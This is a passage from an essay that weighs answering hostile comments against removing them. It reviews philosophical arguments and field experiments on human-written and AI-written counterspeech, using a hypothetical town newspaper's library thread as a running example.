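A site that only answers comments avoids all of this. Critics object to the burden that answering places on other people, and some doubt that it leaves the commenter as free as it seems to.

### The work and risk of answering

Lepoutre (2019), in *Can “More Speech” Counter Ignorant Speech?*, discusses the objection, made by the philosopher Mary Kate McGowan among others, that answering hostile speech puts the burden of writing replies on the people under attack. Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023), in *Counterspeech*, describe a double disadvantage for targets, who have to pay attention to the insult and then work to limit its effect on everyone else. Targets may also attract an online mob.

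Ping and colleagues surveyed 458 people in the United States and found that having been a target of online hate was a key reason people often answered it. Women, younger people and regular witnesses of hate worried more about exposure, retaliation and harassment by third parties. Lepoutre cites evidence that targets rarely answer. Both findings could be right if most targets say nothing and a few do much of the answering.

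Other people can share the work of answering. Some philosophers think everyone has a duty to answer harmful speech when it is safe to do so, much as a passer-by should help someone who is being hurt. Cepollaro and colleagues also discuss giving the job to governments, other organizations or well-known people, or paying groups that represent the targets. In the library thread, the newspaper could ask a staff member to answer so that no gay resident has to. But Cepollaro and colleagues warn against excusing targets altogether before anyone knows who answers most effectively, because it may be the targets themselves.

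This meets the objection about fairness if the newspaper actually provides someone to answer the insult. If it just leaves the insult up, gay residents will have to either answer it themselves or watch it go unanswered.

### Insults that silence the people who would answer

Leaving an insult up can also reduce speech. Lepoutre summarizes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's view that people need visible assurance that society accepts them as equals in order to take part in public life without fear. If ten gay residents read the first library comment and decide not to post, the thread loses ten contributors even though the newspaper has removed nothing. Mill similarly thought that abuse on behalf of the prevailing opinion deters people from expressing unpopular ones, and that discouraging it mattered more than discouraging abuse from the other side.

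The philosopher Rae Langton writes about people who speak but whose words don't have their normal effect. Some speech works only if the speaker has the right standing. A private who shouts "Attack!" at an army has not given it an order. Langton, McGowan and others argue that hateful speech can take standing away from its targets. If readers have learned to dismiss every complaint by a gay resident as oversensitivity, he can post an objection but nobody will treat it as one.

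Langton's work also suggests a way to answer hostile comments. Someone who writes "Keep them out of the library" speaks as though he could decide who belongs there, and other people can refuse to accept that he can, which Langton calls *blocking*. The library's director might reply, "Everyone in town is welcome here, and you don't speak for the library." That would give gay residents an assurance that a silent removal would not. In *Hate Speech in Public Discourse* (2017), Lepoutre accepts that hate speech attacks its targets' dignity, but argues that counterspeech blocks this harm better than a ban would.

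Lepoutre admits that no reply can undo the distress a reader has already felt, whereas a law that deterred people from posting insults could in principle prevent it. Website moderation seldom prevents it, because people have often read an insult before the site removes it.

A site can also answer before anyone posts an insult. Cepollaro and colleagues describe this as inoculating the audience. If the newspaper's announcement mentions that gay residents have run library events for years, a hostile commenter will contradict something readers already know. None of this helps a gay resident who has stopped reading the comments, so a site that relies on replies should check whether the people under attack are still taking part.

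### Replies that repeat the insult

The chess club reply quotes the words "queers are disgusting", so everyone who reads the reply also reads the insult. McGowan compares answering oppressive speech to trying to unring a bell. Robert Simpson explains that this is difficult because it is much easier to draw attention to an idea than away from it. Replying that gay people are not disgusting keeps the thread on the question of whether they are. An official reply can make this worse, because more people notice it.

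Lepoutre cites a study in which people who read a flyer separating vaccine myths from facts were more likely to mistake the myths for facts than people who had not read it. Cepollaro and colleagues cite newer evidence that the risk of this backfiring is often exaggerated. Both findings concern factual errors, so neither is strong evidence about insults.

Lepoutre's solution is *positive counterspeech*, which presents a truth incompatible with the insult without repeating it. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech described racial equality without listing the stereotypes it opposed. Research on misinformation provides some evidence for this approach. People were more likely to reject a false account of how a fire started if they heard another explanation than if they were only told that the account was false. The second reader in the library thread could have left out the quotation and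 written, "A gay man has run the library's chess club for ten years, and we're lucky to have him."

A reply can't always avoid drawing attention to the claim it answers. In Lepoutre's example, anyone who insists that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii reminds people of the myth that he was born in Kenya, because there is hardly any other reason to bring up his birthplace. Similarly, "Gay people are perfectly sane" would be an odd thing to post unless somebody had said the opposite. Fraser (2023) also argues that other theories of how hateful speech works lead to different advice from Lepoutre's, which depends on the idea that the main problem is drawing attention to the insult.

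Some campaigns repeat insults on purpose. After Maria Júlia Coutinho became the first Black weather presenter on Brazil's leading national news programme, the organization Criola put racist online comments on billboards, word for word, in the neighbourhoods they came from. According to Alkiviadou, widely shared videos showed people reacting with discomfort and apologies. But the billboards also brought the insults to Black residents who might never have seen them online. And a commenter who saw his own words on a billboard near his home would know that somebody had worked out roughly where he lived.

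### When hundreds of people reply

#iamhere, a movement that began in Sweden, organizes tens of thousands of people in several countries to post in comment sections that hateful comments dominate. Alkiviadou writes that group replies seem to work better than isolated ones, particularly when they outnumber the hateful comments.

Large numbers of replies can also intimidate people. If 300 strangers each send the library commenter one polite reply, none of them has done anything wrong, but he has 300 messages telling him off. Anyone who half agrees with him will probably keep quiet. People can use the same tactic for any cause. The Indian activist Gurmehar Kaur shared a picture of herself with a placard that blamed war, not Pakistan, for her father's death. She received a lot of public support and abuse, and her abusers could have claimed they were only answering her.

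Many replies aren't polite either. Mathew and colleagues labelled 6,898 YouTube comments that opposed hateful videos, and about 40% used hostile language. The researchers had found the videos by searching for phrases such as "I hate Jews", so replies to milder comments may be calmer.

#iamhere avoids much of this problem because its members try not to confront the original commenter. They post calm, factual comments for other readers. A site can help by letting people endorse a good reply instead of writing another, and by turning off the author's notifications after the first few. Everyone could still read the answers, but the author would not receive each one personally.

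Even calm replies can bury a comment. Alkiviadou says that replies from the group #iamhere can "displace" hateful comments, and if 300 replies push a hateful comment to the sixth page, few people will find it. A defender could fairly respond that nobody has a right to appear on the first page. But if a site would call it reduced distribution when its own software moved a comment to page six, it should recognize that an organized group can have the same effect.

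### When the author deletes the comment

Suppose the first library commenter reads the replies and deletes his comment. New readers can't see it, just as if the newspaper had removed it. Research on counterspeech often counts such deletions as a success. Ping and colleagues, for example, support answering hate by citing a 2016 study which found that replies could lead to deletions and apologies, and another in which empathetic replies led people to delete racist tweets.

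Whether the replies suppressed his speech depends on why he deleted the comment. He may have decided that he was wrong, or he may still dislike the event but feel ashamed that a gay neighbour read what he wrote. In either case the replies persuaded him, whether about gay people or about the decency of saying such a thing. But somebody may instead have warned him that his employer would see the comment, or he may have been unable to face another notification. Then he learned only that speaking would have unpleasant consequences for him.

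Some replies aim to make people face consequences for their comments. Researchers treat warnings about consequences as a standard type of counterspeech, and Mathew and colleagues found them in 728 of their 6,898 comments. One of Chung and colleagues' made-up replies to the comment about immigrants warns the commenter that the police will knock on his door. Mathew and colleagues also counted as counterspeech a comment that asked YouTube to remove a video.

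One sign that a reply pressures rather than persuades is that it would also work against a comment that was true and kind. "Your boss can see this" might work just as well on a gay teacher in a hostile town who had mentioned his husband. The chess club reply would not, because it relies on the insult being unfair.

Some warnings are harder to judge. "This page is public and shows your full name" could help someone who thought he was writing to friends, but it could also be a threat if it comes from an angry stranger. "I've sent this to your boss" is a penalty. A legal warning may be good advice if the comment is illegal where its author lives, but otherwise it is a bluff.

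Mill drew the line roughly between disapproval and loss of livelihood. He thought that people with secure incomes should be able to bear others thinking and speaking ill of them, but that depriving someone of the means to earn a living was as bad as imprisoning him. By that standard, readers may tell the library commenter that he was cruel but shouldn't try to get him sacked, unless perhaps his job is to decide who gets into the library.

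A commenter pressured into deleting his own comment can have fewer protections than one whose comment is removed. If he deletes it because strangers threatened his job, he gets no statement of reasons and has no decision to appeal, and the deletion won't appear in any count of removals.

Researchers could learn more by asking authors why they deleted their comments and following what they post next. Suppose a warning and an appeal to empathy each lead 20 out of 100 authors to delete. The two replies would look equally effective if researchers only counted deletions. But if 16 of the 20 who deleted after the warning later repeat the insult from anonymous accounts, compared with 5 of the 20 who deleted after the appeal, then the warning mostly led people to hide their views, as Mill said stigma does.

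Deletion is still worth measuring because it spares later readers the hostile comment, but it can't show that a reply persuaded anyone. Cepollaro and colleagues argue that researchers need a clearer idea of what a successful reply is. They note that studies tend to measure how much hate speech people post rather than whether its targets feel reassured.

They imagine two answers to somebody who has convinced ten people that dieting has no health benefits. One attacks the speaker's credibility and changes nine people's minds, but none of them learns why the claim is false. The other presents data and changes five people's minds, and those five understand the evidence. The first answer persuades more people, but attacking the speaker's credibility could work just as well if the claim were true, so site operators who care about free discussion have a reason to prefer the second.

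### When the site or the state replies

Asking an institution to reply spares the targets from having to do it themselves, but it also gives the institution another way to influence debate. Some philosophers, including Corey Brettschneider and Katharine Gelber, want the state to take the lead. Politicians can condemn hateful speech, schools can teach against it, and public money can pay civil rights groups to answer it. The people they criticize remain free to respond. But a commenter who receives a personal reply from the mayor's office may wonder what else the mayor could do to him. A general statement about the library would be less intimidating. Paying independent groups to reply would keep officials out of the thread, though officials would still choose the groups.

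Unlike ordinary commenters, a website can pin its reply to the top of the thread, attach a note that nobody can avoid, and decide which comments get an answer. In *Moody*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated labelling, ranking and removing posts as parts of the same editorial control. If a newspaper adds critical notes to insults by supporters of Party A but ignores equally bad ones by supporters of Party B, it has taken sides even though every comment stays up.

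Answering doesn't fix the bias in automated moderation either, because the software would send critical replies to the same people whose jokes it now removes. The newspaper should therefore sign its replies, publish its rule for when it replies, let commenters respond, and audit its replies for bias as it would audit removals.

### Comments that a site has to remove

Brandeis's condition that there must be time for discussion means that some comments should be removed rather than answered. If someone writes "I'll be waiting outside the library on Thursday with a knife", there is no false belief to correct, and even a good reply won't make anyone safer. The newspaper should remove the threat, keep a copy and call the police.

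Replying to a comment doesn't protect private information. If somebody posts the chess club organizer's home address, a reply leaves the address on the page and may draw attention to it. Removing the address doesn't suppress an opinion, since the commenter can still say whatever he likes about the organizer.

Incitement is harder to identify. Brandeis distinguished it from advocacy, and would have protected even advocacy of lawbreaking if nothing suggested that anyone would act on it immediately. "The council should close the library to gay groups" is advocacy, and readers have time to argue with it. "They're going in now, come and stop them", posted on the evening of the event, is incitement. Mill was stricter about when the law could punish incitement. He thought it could punish someone for encouraging the killing of a tyrant only if an act followed and was probably connected to the encouragement.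 That may be a good rule for a court, which acts afterwards, but it is a poor one for a moderator who can still prevent the act.

These exceptions don't cover most insults. The first library comment contains no threat, no private information and no call for immediate action, so a site that chose to answer it would have time.

### What survives of the argument

Replying to a comment avoids one form of suppression, because the site doesn't stop other people from reading it. This matters most when the site has made a mistake. If the newspaper wrongly removes the biscuits joke, readers can't see that it was a joke, but if it leaves the joke up and wrongly scolds the writer, they can read both comments and point out the mistake. Mill thought people could trust their judgement only as long as others were free to correct it, and a mistaken reply is much easier to correct than a mistaken removal.

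The second premise, that a reply prevents no speech from being heard, is true of only some replies. It is true when one neighbour mentions the chess club and says nothing more. It is less certain when the mayor replies, or when 300 strangers reply on the same evening, and it is false when the commenter deletes what he wrote because someone has threatened to tell his boss.

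## How to write a reply: field experiments with human-written messages

A reply can leave people free to speak and still do nothing about the hostility. It is worth writing only if it improves the commenter's behaviour, helps the people he insulted or influences bystanders. Anyone answering the first library comment, "Queers are disgusting. Keep them out of the library," has to decide who should write the reply, whether to post it publicly and what to say. Researchers have tested each of these choices, mostly on Twitter.

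### Why most people don't reply

In the *Sanctioning hate* experiments, few participants on an online platform answered hate speech without prompting. People who liked the group under attack were more likely to answer, but gender and education made no real difference.

Participants were much more willing to reply to hateful comments when they could see that somebody else already had. Telling them beforehand that such comments were inappropriate didn't help, and may have made them less willing. A newspaper might therefore get more replies by having a staff member post the first one than by putting its rules at the top of the thread. However, participants in the experiment faced no risk of retaliation, which is a real worry in a town where people know one another.

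The survey by Ping and colleagues suggests that people who hesitate to reply need different kinds of help. Some feared exposure or retaliation, but they tended to be satisfied with the replies they wrote for the survey. Others found writing replies upsetting or didn't know how to do it well, and they rated their own replies as less effective. Nobody tested the replies on real commenters, so these ratings show the writers' confidence rather than their skill. The newspaper could let the first group reply through a shared staff account and give the second group examples to adapt.

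People who had been targets of online hate often replied to vent or to confront the commenter, while people who hadn't were more likely to want to show support for inclusion. Replies meant to show support may be better for bystanders, because a reply written to vent can easily become another insult.

### Replying as a group

Organized groups try to make replying less frightening. The best known is #jagärhär, the original Swedish branch of #iamhere. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Research Review* reports that the whole network has more than 150,000 members in at least 17 countries. Members of the Swedish group said they felt braver and safer when they replied together, since a lone dissenter attracts attacks.

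The members write mainly for undecided readers and hope to encourage more people to reply, according to *#iamhere*, a study based on interviews and observation.

The best evidence on what such groups achieve comes from their German branch, #ichbinhier. The broadcaster DW reported that the group gained almost 30,000 members in under four months. For *Social Norms and Xenophobia*, Sonntag (2019) collected about 12 million comments from the Facebook pages of 85 German-language news outlets. The group replied on only one or two articles a day, so its organizers often had to choose between articles with similar numbers of comments and similar amounts of hate. Sonntag compared people who had been active on the chosen articles with those who had been active on the similar articles that were not chosen.

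In a typical week, about 25% of the people in the study wrote or endorsed a xenophobic comment. The group's replies cut that share by 5.3 percentage points, or about a fifth, but the effect lasted only about two weeks. People who occasionally posted such comments changed the most, while those who posted them more than once a week hardly changed. A direct reply to someone's comment had more effect than a general objection elsewhere in the thread.

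Some of these people were probably avoiding arguments rather than changing their minds. They commented less on politics and immigration and slightly more on sport and the weather. Few of the replies contained new facts, which is partly why Sonntag thinks they worked mainly as a social punishment.

The group's replies also drew up to 20% more newcomers to an article who had never joined one of its efforts, and these newcomers were more moderate than commenters on the runner-up articles. The number of hateful comments stayed about the same, but they made up a smaller share of what people outside the group wrote and liked.

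The organizers didn't choose the articles at random, so some hidden difference between the chosen articles and the runners-up could explain part of the result. *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (2020) points out that when one group becomes more visible, it may also provoke its opponents to post more.

### Who should reply

*Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (Munger, 2016) tested whether it matters who replies. The experiment covered 242 Twitter users who had directed the n-word at somebody else and regularly used offensive language. Munger included only accounts that appeared to belong to white men or were anonymous, and left out people who seemed to be joking with friends.

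Munger assigned each man, largely at random, to a control group that got no reply or to one of four groups that got a reply saying "there are real people who are hurt" by such harassment. The wording was the same for all four groups, but the account that sent it varied. Its name and cartoon picture suggested either a white or a black man, and it had either at least 500 followers or at most 10. Munger controlled all the accounts and had bought the followers.

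Only replies from the white accounts with many followers clearly reduced use of the slur. In the week after the reply, the people they answered used it 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group. Over a month the difference averaged 0.11 a day, and after two months Munger could no longer detect a difference. By Munger's estimate, the 50 people in this group used the slur 186 fewer times over the month, or about four fewer uses each.

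The other accounts may have helped a little, but with about 50 people in each group the experiment was too small to rank them. The results were even less precise for the 84 users who showed their real name or face, because splitting them into five groups left only about 17 in each. Among these users, a reply from a black account with few followers seemed to increase use of the slur by 0.28 times a day in the first week, but a few angry men could have produced the whole increase.

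The result supports asking for a reply from someone the commenter respects. If the first library commenter belongs to the angling club, its president may influence him more than a stranger would. Gay residents may still want to reply themselves, and their replies could do more for bystanders, whose reactions Munger didn't measure.

### Public replies and private support

A hostile commenter's later comments don't show whether a reply helped the person attacked. *Combating the Harassment of Online Activists in Authoritarian Settings* (Ferrali and Larreguy, 2024) examines both the attackers' later comments and the effect on the people they attacked. It analyses an experiment that a campaigning organization ran on Twitter in 2023. The paper doesn't name the country because its government, which has jailed people for up to four years for criticizing it online, might punish the organization.

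The organization identified people who had harassed supporters of the opposition, and paired them with their victims. It then randomly chose among three responses:

- It did nothing.
- It replied publicly to the abusive post, called it harassment, told the victim "you are not alone" and said that it had reported the post to Twitter.
- It reported the post and sent much the same message privately to the victim. The harasser did not see it.

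The analysis covered 1,020 victims, of whom 496 received public support and 97 received private support. The table compares them with victims who received neither:

| | Public reply | Private message |
|---|---:|---:|
| Victim's own posts | −13% | +19% |
| Victim's replies to other people | −13% | +25% |
| Other people's replies to the victim | −26% | +29% |

Most of these changes are too uncertain to rely on individually, but the evidence for a difference between public and private support is stronger. If both kinds of support had the same effect, a gap in victims' overall activity as large as the one Ferrali and Larreguy found would occur by chance only about 5% of the time.

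The researchers think the public replies frightened people by drawing attention to the dispute. The victims' drop in activity was clearest soon after the reply, but their followers engaged less with their posts for the rest of the study. Followers may have worried that they would become targets too.

Neither response had any detectable effect on how many posts the harassers sent their victims or how abusive they were. Many of their accounts looked fake, and government agents may have run some of them. A reply about hurt feelings would be unlikely to discourage someone who is paid to harass people. Twitter also decided that the reported posts weren't harassment, so the harassers faced no penalty.

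A town newspaper in a democracy shouldn't assume that its public replies would silence gay residents. But a resident who isn't open about his sexuality may have similar reasons to avoid attention. If a hostile comment names someone, a moderator can write to that person privately, offer support and ask whether he wants a public reply. The experiment didn't test private messages to the commenter, so it can't show whether they would work better than correcting him publicly.

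### The main kinds of message

Researchers have tested or observed several kinds of reply. These examples all answer the first library comment:

| Message | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Points out that the comment hurts people | "It really hurts your gay neighbours to read this." |
| Perspective-taking | Asks the author to imagine being the target | "Imagine being gay and finding this on your own town's page." |
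| Analogy | Asks the author to remember being attacked | "Has a stranger ever insulted you online? This feels the same." |
| Perspective-getting | Passes on a target's experience | "My brother is gay, and comments like this stay with him for days." |
| Warning of consequences | Reminds the author who might see the comment | "Your mum can read this, you know." |
| Disapproval | Objects to the author's behaviour | "Be angry if you like, but don't talk about people that way." |
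| Humour | Uses a joke to calm things down | A picture of a cat lying on a keyboard, captioned "No more typing today" |
| Factual correction | Gives evidence against the insult | "A gay man has run the library's chess club for ten years." |

The categories overlap. "My brother is gay" both appeals to empathy and reports someone's experience, and a writer can combine a fact with disapproval, as the second reader in the library thread did.

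### Empathy, humour and warnings

In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) compared three of these messages. Over eight weeks in the winter of 2020–21, they found English-language tweets that attacked immigrants or ethnic minorities. They randomly assigned each tweet's author to receive an empathetic reply, a warning or a humorous picture, each with a 20% chance, or no reply, with a 40% chance. The replies came within a day, from accounts that revealed nothing about the replier's gender or ethnicity. The analysis covered 1,350 tweet authors.

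Only empathy had consistent effects. It reduced the number of xenophobic tweets people sent over the next four weeks by about 1.3 per person (0.10 standard deviations), though the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to nearly three tweets per person.

People who received an empathetic reply were also 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet, or roughly one extra deletion for every 12 replies.

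But they sent 91.6 fewer tweets overall, of which only 1.3 were xenophobic. If the estimates are right, nearly 99% of the tweets that the replies prevented were not xenophobic, which should worry anyone who prefers replies because they leave people free to speak. The researchers hadn't planned to test the total number of tweets separately, and the result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran. They recommended that future studies look for this kind of chilling effect.

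Humour and warnings had smaller effects that could easily be due to chance. The warnings were mild reminders that friends and family could see the tweet, so the experiment didn't test threats to contact someone's employer. Still, it gives no reason to use warnings when a kinder message seems to work better.

### Asking the author to see the target's side

Four years later, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger experiment that also measured how bystanders reacted. It covered 2,102 people, mostly in the United States, who had posted xenophobic tweets between November 2021 and January 2022. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of them to receive no reply and gave the rest an equal chance of receiving a perspective-taking message, an analogy, a perspective-getting message or simple disapproval.

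| | No reply | Disapproval | The three perspective messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Authors who deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Average likes for the tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Share of the author's later tweets that were xenophobic | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The perspective messages led to about one extra deletion for every 28 replies, less than half the rate in the earlier experiment. The newer figure is probably the better guide, because 1,093 people received these messages, compared with 259 who received the empathetic reply in 2021.

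The effect on authors' later tweets was too uncertain to count as evidence that they became less hostile. This time there was also little sign that replies made people tweet less in general.

The fall in likes suggests that a reply can influence people who merely read the exchange. Deletions can't easily explain the fall, even though the researchers counted deleted tweets as having no likes. If the deleted tweets were typical, the extra deletions would have reduced the average by only about 4%, but it fell by 54%. Perhaps readers who saw a thoughtful objection became less willing to endorse the insult in public. The averages are small, though, and the result is less certain than the one for deletions. Retweets also fell, but that could have been chance.

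Analogies did slightly better than the other perspective messages, but the differences were too small to show that one works best. Disapproval might help a little too. *Don't @ Me* (Munger, 2021) describes an earlier experiment on rude political arguments, in which replies that made a moral appeal reduced incivility more than replies that didn't. Someone who wants to express disapproval should probably explain what is wrong with the comment.

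The people who posted the tweets wrote 418 answers to these replies. Of these, 180 repeated the insult or attacked the person who had replied, 13 were apologetic, and the other 225 were neutral. The researchers found no evidence that any of the messages provoked more attacks than the others. Volunteers who reply to hostile comments are much more likely to receive abuse than an apology, and they should feel free to stop reading the answers.

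### Facts and plain opinions

None of these randomized experiments tested factual correction, so the evidence for it comes mainly from studies of how bystanders react. In research that the Dangerous Speech Project summarizes, factual answers to rude comments under newspaper articles made the discussion seem more thoughtful to other readers, who then became more willing to comment.

A reply may not need facts. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* examined more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years from 2015. Simple opinions without insults, even those without facts, preceded the least hateful discussion. Sarcasm sometimes helped too, particularly when organized extremist groups were involved.

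The researchers compared similar discussions, but they didn't control who replied or how. People may offer calm opinions in threads that are already calming down and use sarcasm in the worst ones. The finding is still encouraging for people who worry that they don't have the right statistics, because a reply such as "I'm glad the library is doing this" takes no research and doesn't repeat the insult.

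### Insults and people missing from the results

All of these results depend on how the researchers counted hostile posts. Munger counted uses of one slur. Gennaro and colleagues counted a later tweet as xenophobic only if it contained a word from their list and Perspective gave it at least a 50% chance of being severely toxic. By either method, someone who switched from slurs to "keep those people out" would seem to have improved. Counting deleted tweets avoids this problem, which is one reason to trust that measure more.

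The experiments also lost some of the worst offenders. Gennaro and colleagues had to exclude 253 people, about a tenth of those who entered the study, because Twitter suspended them while it was running. This could distort the results if replies affected who was suspended. Suppose 100 people receive a reply and 100 don't. In each group, 10 extremists post 50 hateful tweets a month and the other 90 people post 2 each. If the replies only prompt readers to report the extremists who received them, and Twitter suspends all 10, the average is 2 tweets among the remaining people who received a reply and 6.8 in the other group, so the replies would seem to have greatly improved people's behaviour even though nobody had changed.

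That probably didn't happen here, since the groups lost similar numbers of people, though the perspective-getting group lost slightly fewer. The results for deletion and likes also held when the researchers included the missing people using assumed values. Munger instead treated people who had stopped tweeting publicly as having stopped using the slur. Assuming that they had kept using it as before reduced the main effect only from 0.26 to 0.25 uses a day.

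Both experiments on empathy and perspective messages also had only four weeks of follow-up and tested a single reply from a stranger. Commenters on a town newspaper's page may get several replies over a year from people they know, which could work better or lead them to ignore replies.

### Replies compared with removal

None of these experiments compared a reply with removal. Facebook's deletions roughly halved authors' rule-breaking over the following week. That is a bigger proportional effect than Sonntag found for replies, but the two studies covered different rules, countries and kinds of comment. Deletion also came with an official warning from Facebook, which could suspend the author.

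A 2023 experiment by Jiménez Durán, discussed by Ferrali and Larreguy, is the closest thing to a comparison for targets. In a democratic country, reporting randomly chosen hateful tweets made Twitter more likely to remove them. The people who posted them were as active as before, but the people they had attacked became more active. Removal may therefore help targets even when it doesn't change the poster's behaviour, but it is unclear whether a public reply would do the same.

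The newspaper could compare removing insults with answering them by taking those that break its rules, removing a random half and replying to the rest. It should leave threats and private information out of the experiment and remove them all. It would then need to check whether the people who posted the insults insulted anyone again, whether gay residents kept commenting and how other readers responded.

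If 20% of authors post another insult within a month of a removal and 30% do after a reply, the newspaper would need about 290 authors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 rule-breaking comments a week, finding them would take at least 29 weeks, even if every comment came from a different person and was suitable for the experiment. A large platform could collect enough comments in a day.

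## How to answer at scale: machine-written replies, message campaigns and crowd-written notes

The newspaper can ask a member of staff to answer each of its 20 hostile comments a week, but a site with 10,000 hostile comments can't. If a considered reply takes five minutes, answering them all would take 833 hours, or about 104 eight-hour shifts. Staff would spend those shifts reading abuse, and many people would read the insults before anyone replied. Even #ichbinhier, with its thousands of volunteers, covered only one or two articles a day.

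Software can write replies much faster than people can. A site can also send one message to many people before they post anything hostile, or let its users write public notes that appear beneath a post.

### Machine-written replies on X

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested whether a language model could write better replies than the stock messages used in earlier experiments. In June and July 2024 they searched X for words associated with religious and ethnic groups, read the results to find hateful posts, and randomly divided the users who wrote them into five groups. One group received no reply. Two received a stock message written by people, either an appeal to empathy or a warning of consequences. The last two received an empathetic reply or a warning that Llama 3, a Meta model, had written for that particular post.

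The researchers told Llama 3 to explain why the post was harmful in two or three short sentences, 30 to 40 words in all. They checked the replies for tone and sent them from accounts that looked like ordinary users', with unisex English names and a history of harmless remarks about things like sunsets. They followed the authors for two weeks and told them about the experiment when it was over. The analysis covered 2,664 people:

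| | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No reply | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Stock empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Stock warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

The last column compares the average Perspective score of each person's posts before and after the reply.

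Only the stock warning clearly reduced hateful posts, by about one per person, or 11%. Adjusted for earlier behaviour, the tailored warning led to 0.84 more hateful posts per person than the stock one. Tailored empathetic replies made people 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete the original post than if nobody had replied, and raised toxicity by 2.8 points compared with stock empathetic replies.

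The evidence that tailored replies backfired is fairly weak. On three measures, the researchers compared each of four kinds of reply with no reply, and each tailored reply with its stock version, making 18 comparisons. Chance alone would make about one of them look significant. Four did, but only narrowly, and none would pass a strict correction for the number of tests. People who received tailored empathy also wrote fewer hateful posts than people who received no reply, though that difference could easily be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that tailoring the replies brought no benefit.

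Among the stock messages, warnings worked and empathy did not, which is the reverse of what Hangartner and colleagues had found on the same site in the winter of 2020–21. Bär and colleagues suggest that X had become more hostile and that people there faced fewer repercussions. That might explain why empathy stopped working, but it makes the success of the warnings more puzzling, since a warning should carry less weight where people expect fewer consequences. The wording may matter, as one example in the paper warns that such posts "can damage your personal and professional reputation", which is harsher than a reminder that friends and family can see the tweet. A reply like that could also put pressure on someone who had written nothing hateful.

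### Why the tailored replies may have failed

Bär and colleagues think some people recognized the tailored replies as machine-written. People often react badly to empathy from a machine, and the effect of a warning about social norms depends on who gives it. The experiment tracked what people posted but didn't measure what they suspected, so it can't test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that a tailored reply gives the commenter something to argue with. Unlike "This is hate speech", a reply such as "Your claim that immigrants are parasites ignores their suffering" invites the commenter to defend the claim.

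Some people may have been especially hard to persuade. Subscribers to X Premium, whose posts X promotes, wrote more hateful posts after receiving tailored empathetic messages than non-subscribers did.

Llama 3 dates from 2024, and much stronger models now exist. The researchers also tried GPT-4 and saw no real difference in the quality of the replies, but a 2026 model might sound less like a machine. Better writing won't help much, though, if people simply dislike being lectured by a stranger.

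In the experiment, people decided which posts were hateful, whereas a fully automated system would also have replied to some harmless ones.

### Giving the model more context

Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, looked for better ways to tailor a reply. They compared 36 set-ups in which Llama 2, an even older model, answered toxic comments from political communities on Reddit. Some set-ups gave the model up to two earlier messages from the thread. Others gave it ten of the commenter's previous posts, or a summary of 20 that described the commenter's style and interests. The researchers also trained some versions on Reddit conversations or on collections of human-written replies to hate.

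Online raters found the machine-written replies more suitable and more persuasive when a simple prompt included both the conversation and the commenter's history. Several of the other methods made the replies worse. The raters had not written the toxic comments, so their ratings don't measure how the commenters would have reacted.

For the library thread, this supports giving the model the earlier comments, which could also stop it from scolding the author of the biscuits joke. Using a commenter's history is riskier. "You wrote in March that your own sister is gay" might be the most persuasive reply possible, but the commenter would also learn that the newspaper had been reading his old posts.

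### What bystanders think of a bot

A reply that fails to change the commenter may still help the people who read it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Echoes of Norms*, 2026) tested this with 52 people in China, aged 18 to 27, who opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet when they saw it. On an imitation of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, each participant chose eight topics and read a hateful post on each, followed by a reply written by GPT-5. The replies came from a bot called Civilbot, which a tag identified as part of the platform.

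Participants gave the replies an average of 3.3 out of 5 for credibility but only 2.8 for the strength of their reasons. Many found the arguments shallow or irrelevant, and some complained that the replies sounded too much like AI. A few thought the bot had attacked people who were only giving an opinion, or had misread a post.

Replies that offered facts or reasoning scored better than replies that condemned the author or expressed solidarity with the target, especially when the tone was friendly. One participant said a robot's declaration of support "changes nothing", because the robot is only typing words. A newspaper's bot should therefore probably write "The library is open to everyone, and a gay man has run its chess club for ten years" rather than "I stand with our gay neighbours", which a member of staff could write sincerely.

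The replies only slightly increased participants' confidence in answering hate and their willingness to join in. Interviews suggest that this small average hides several opposing reactions:

- Some participants borrowed the bot's arguments or felt encouraged to add their own.
- Some thought the bot had answered for them, so they could just "like" its reply.
- Some saw a weak reply and lost confidence, because if AI couldn't answer well, they doubted that they could.
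- Some saw a weak reply and wanted to write a better one.

A site that wants its users to answer one another could have its bot wait an hour and reply only if nobody else has. That would give the second reader in the library thread time to mention the chess club himself.

The participants were mostly students and rated the replies in a simulation, where nobody could attack them for joining in. The study shows that people can find an openly labelled bot fairly credible. But because participants saw no human-written replies to hateful comments, it doesn't show whether they would have preferred the same words from a person.

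### AI in longer conversations

Research on political persuasion seems at first to contradict these disappointing results. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' opinions on British political issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. The AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, both AI and professional fundraisers were compared with a conversation about something else, and the AI increased charity donations by over three times as much as the fundraisers did.

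The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full length and 12 with the limits.

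A comment thread imposes similar limits. Bär and colleagues sent each person one reply of up to 40 words, whereas the conversations with AI typically lasted 14 minutes and participants had agreed to have them. Even a much better model might therefore have little effect in one short reply.

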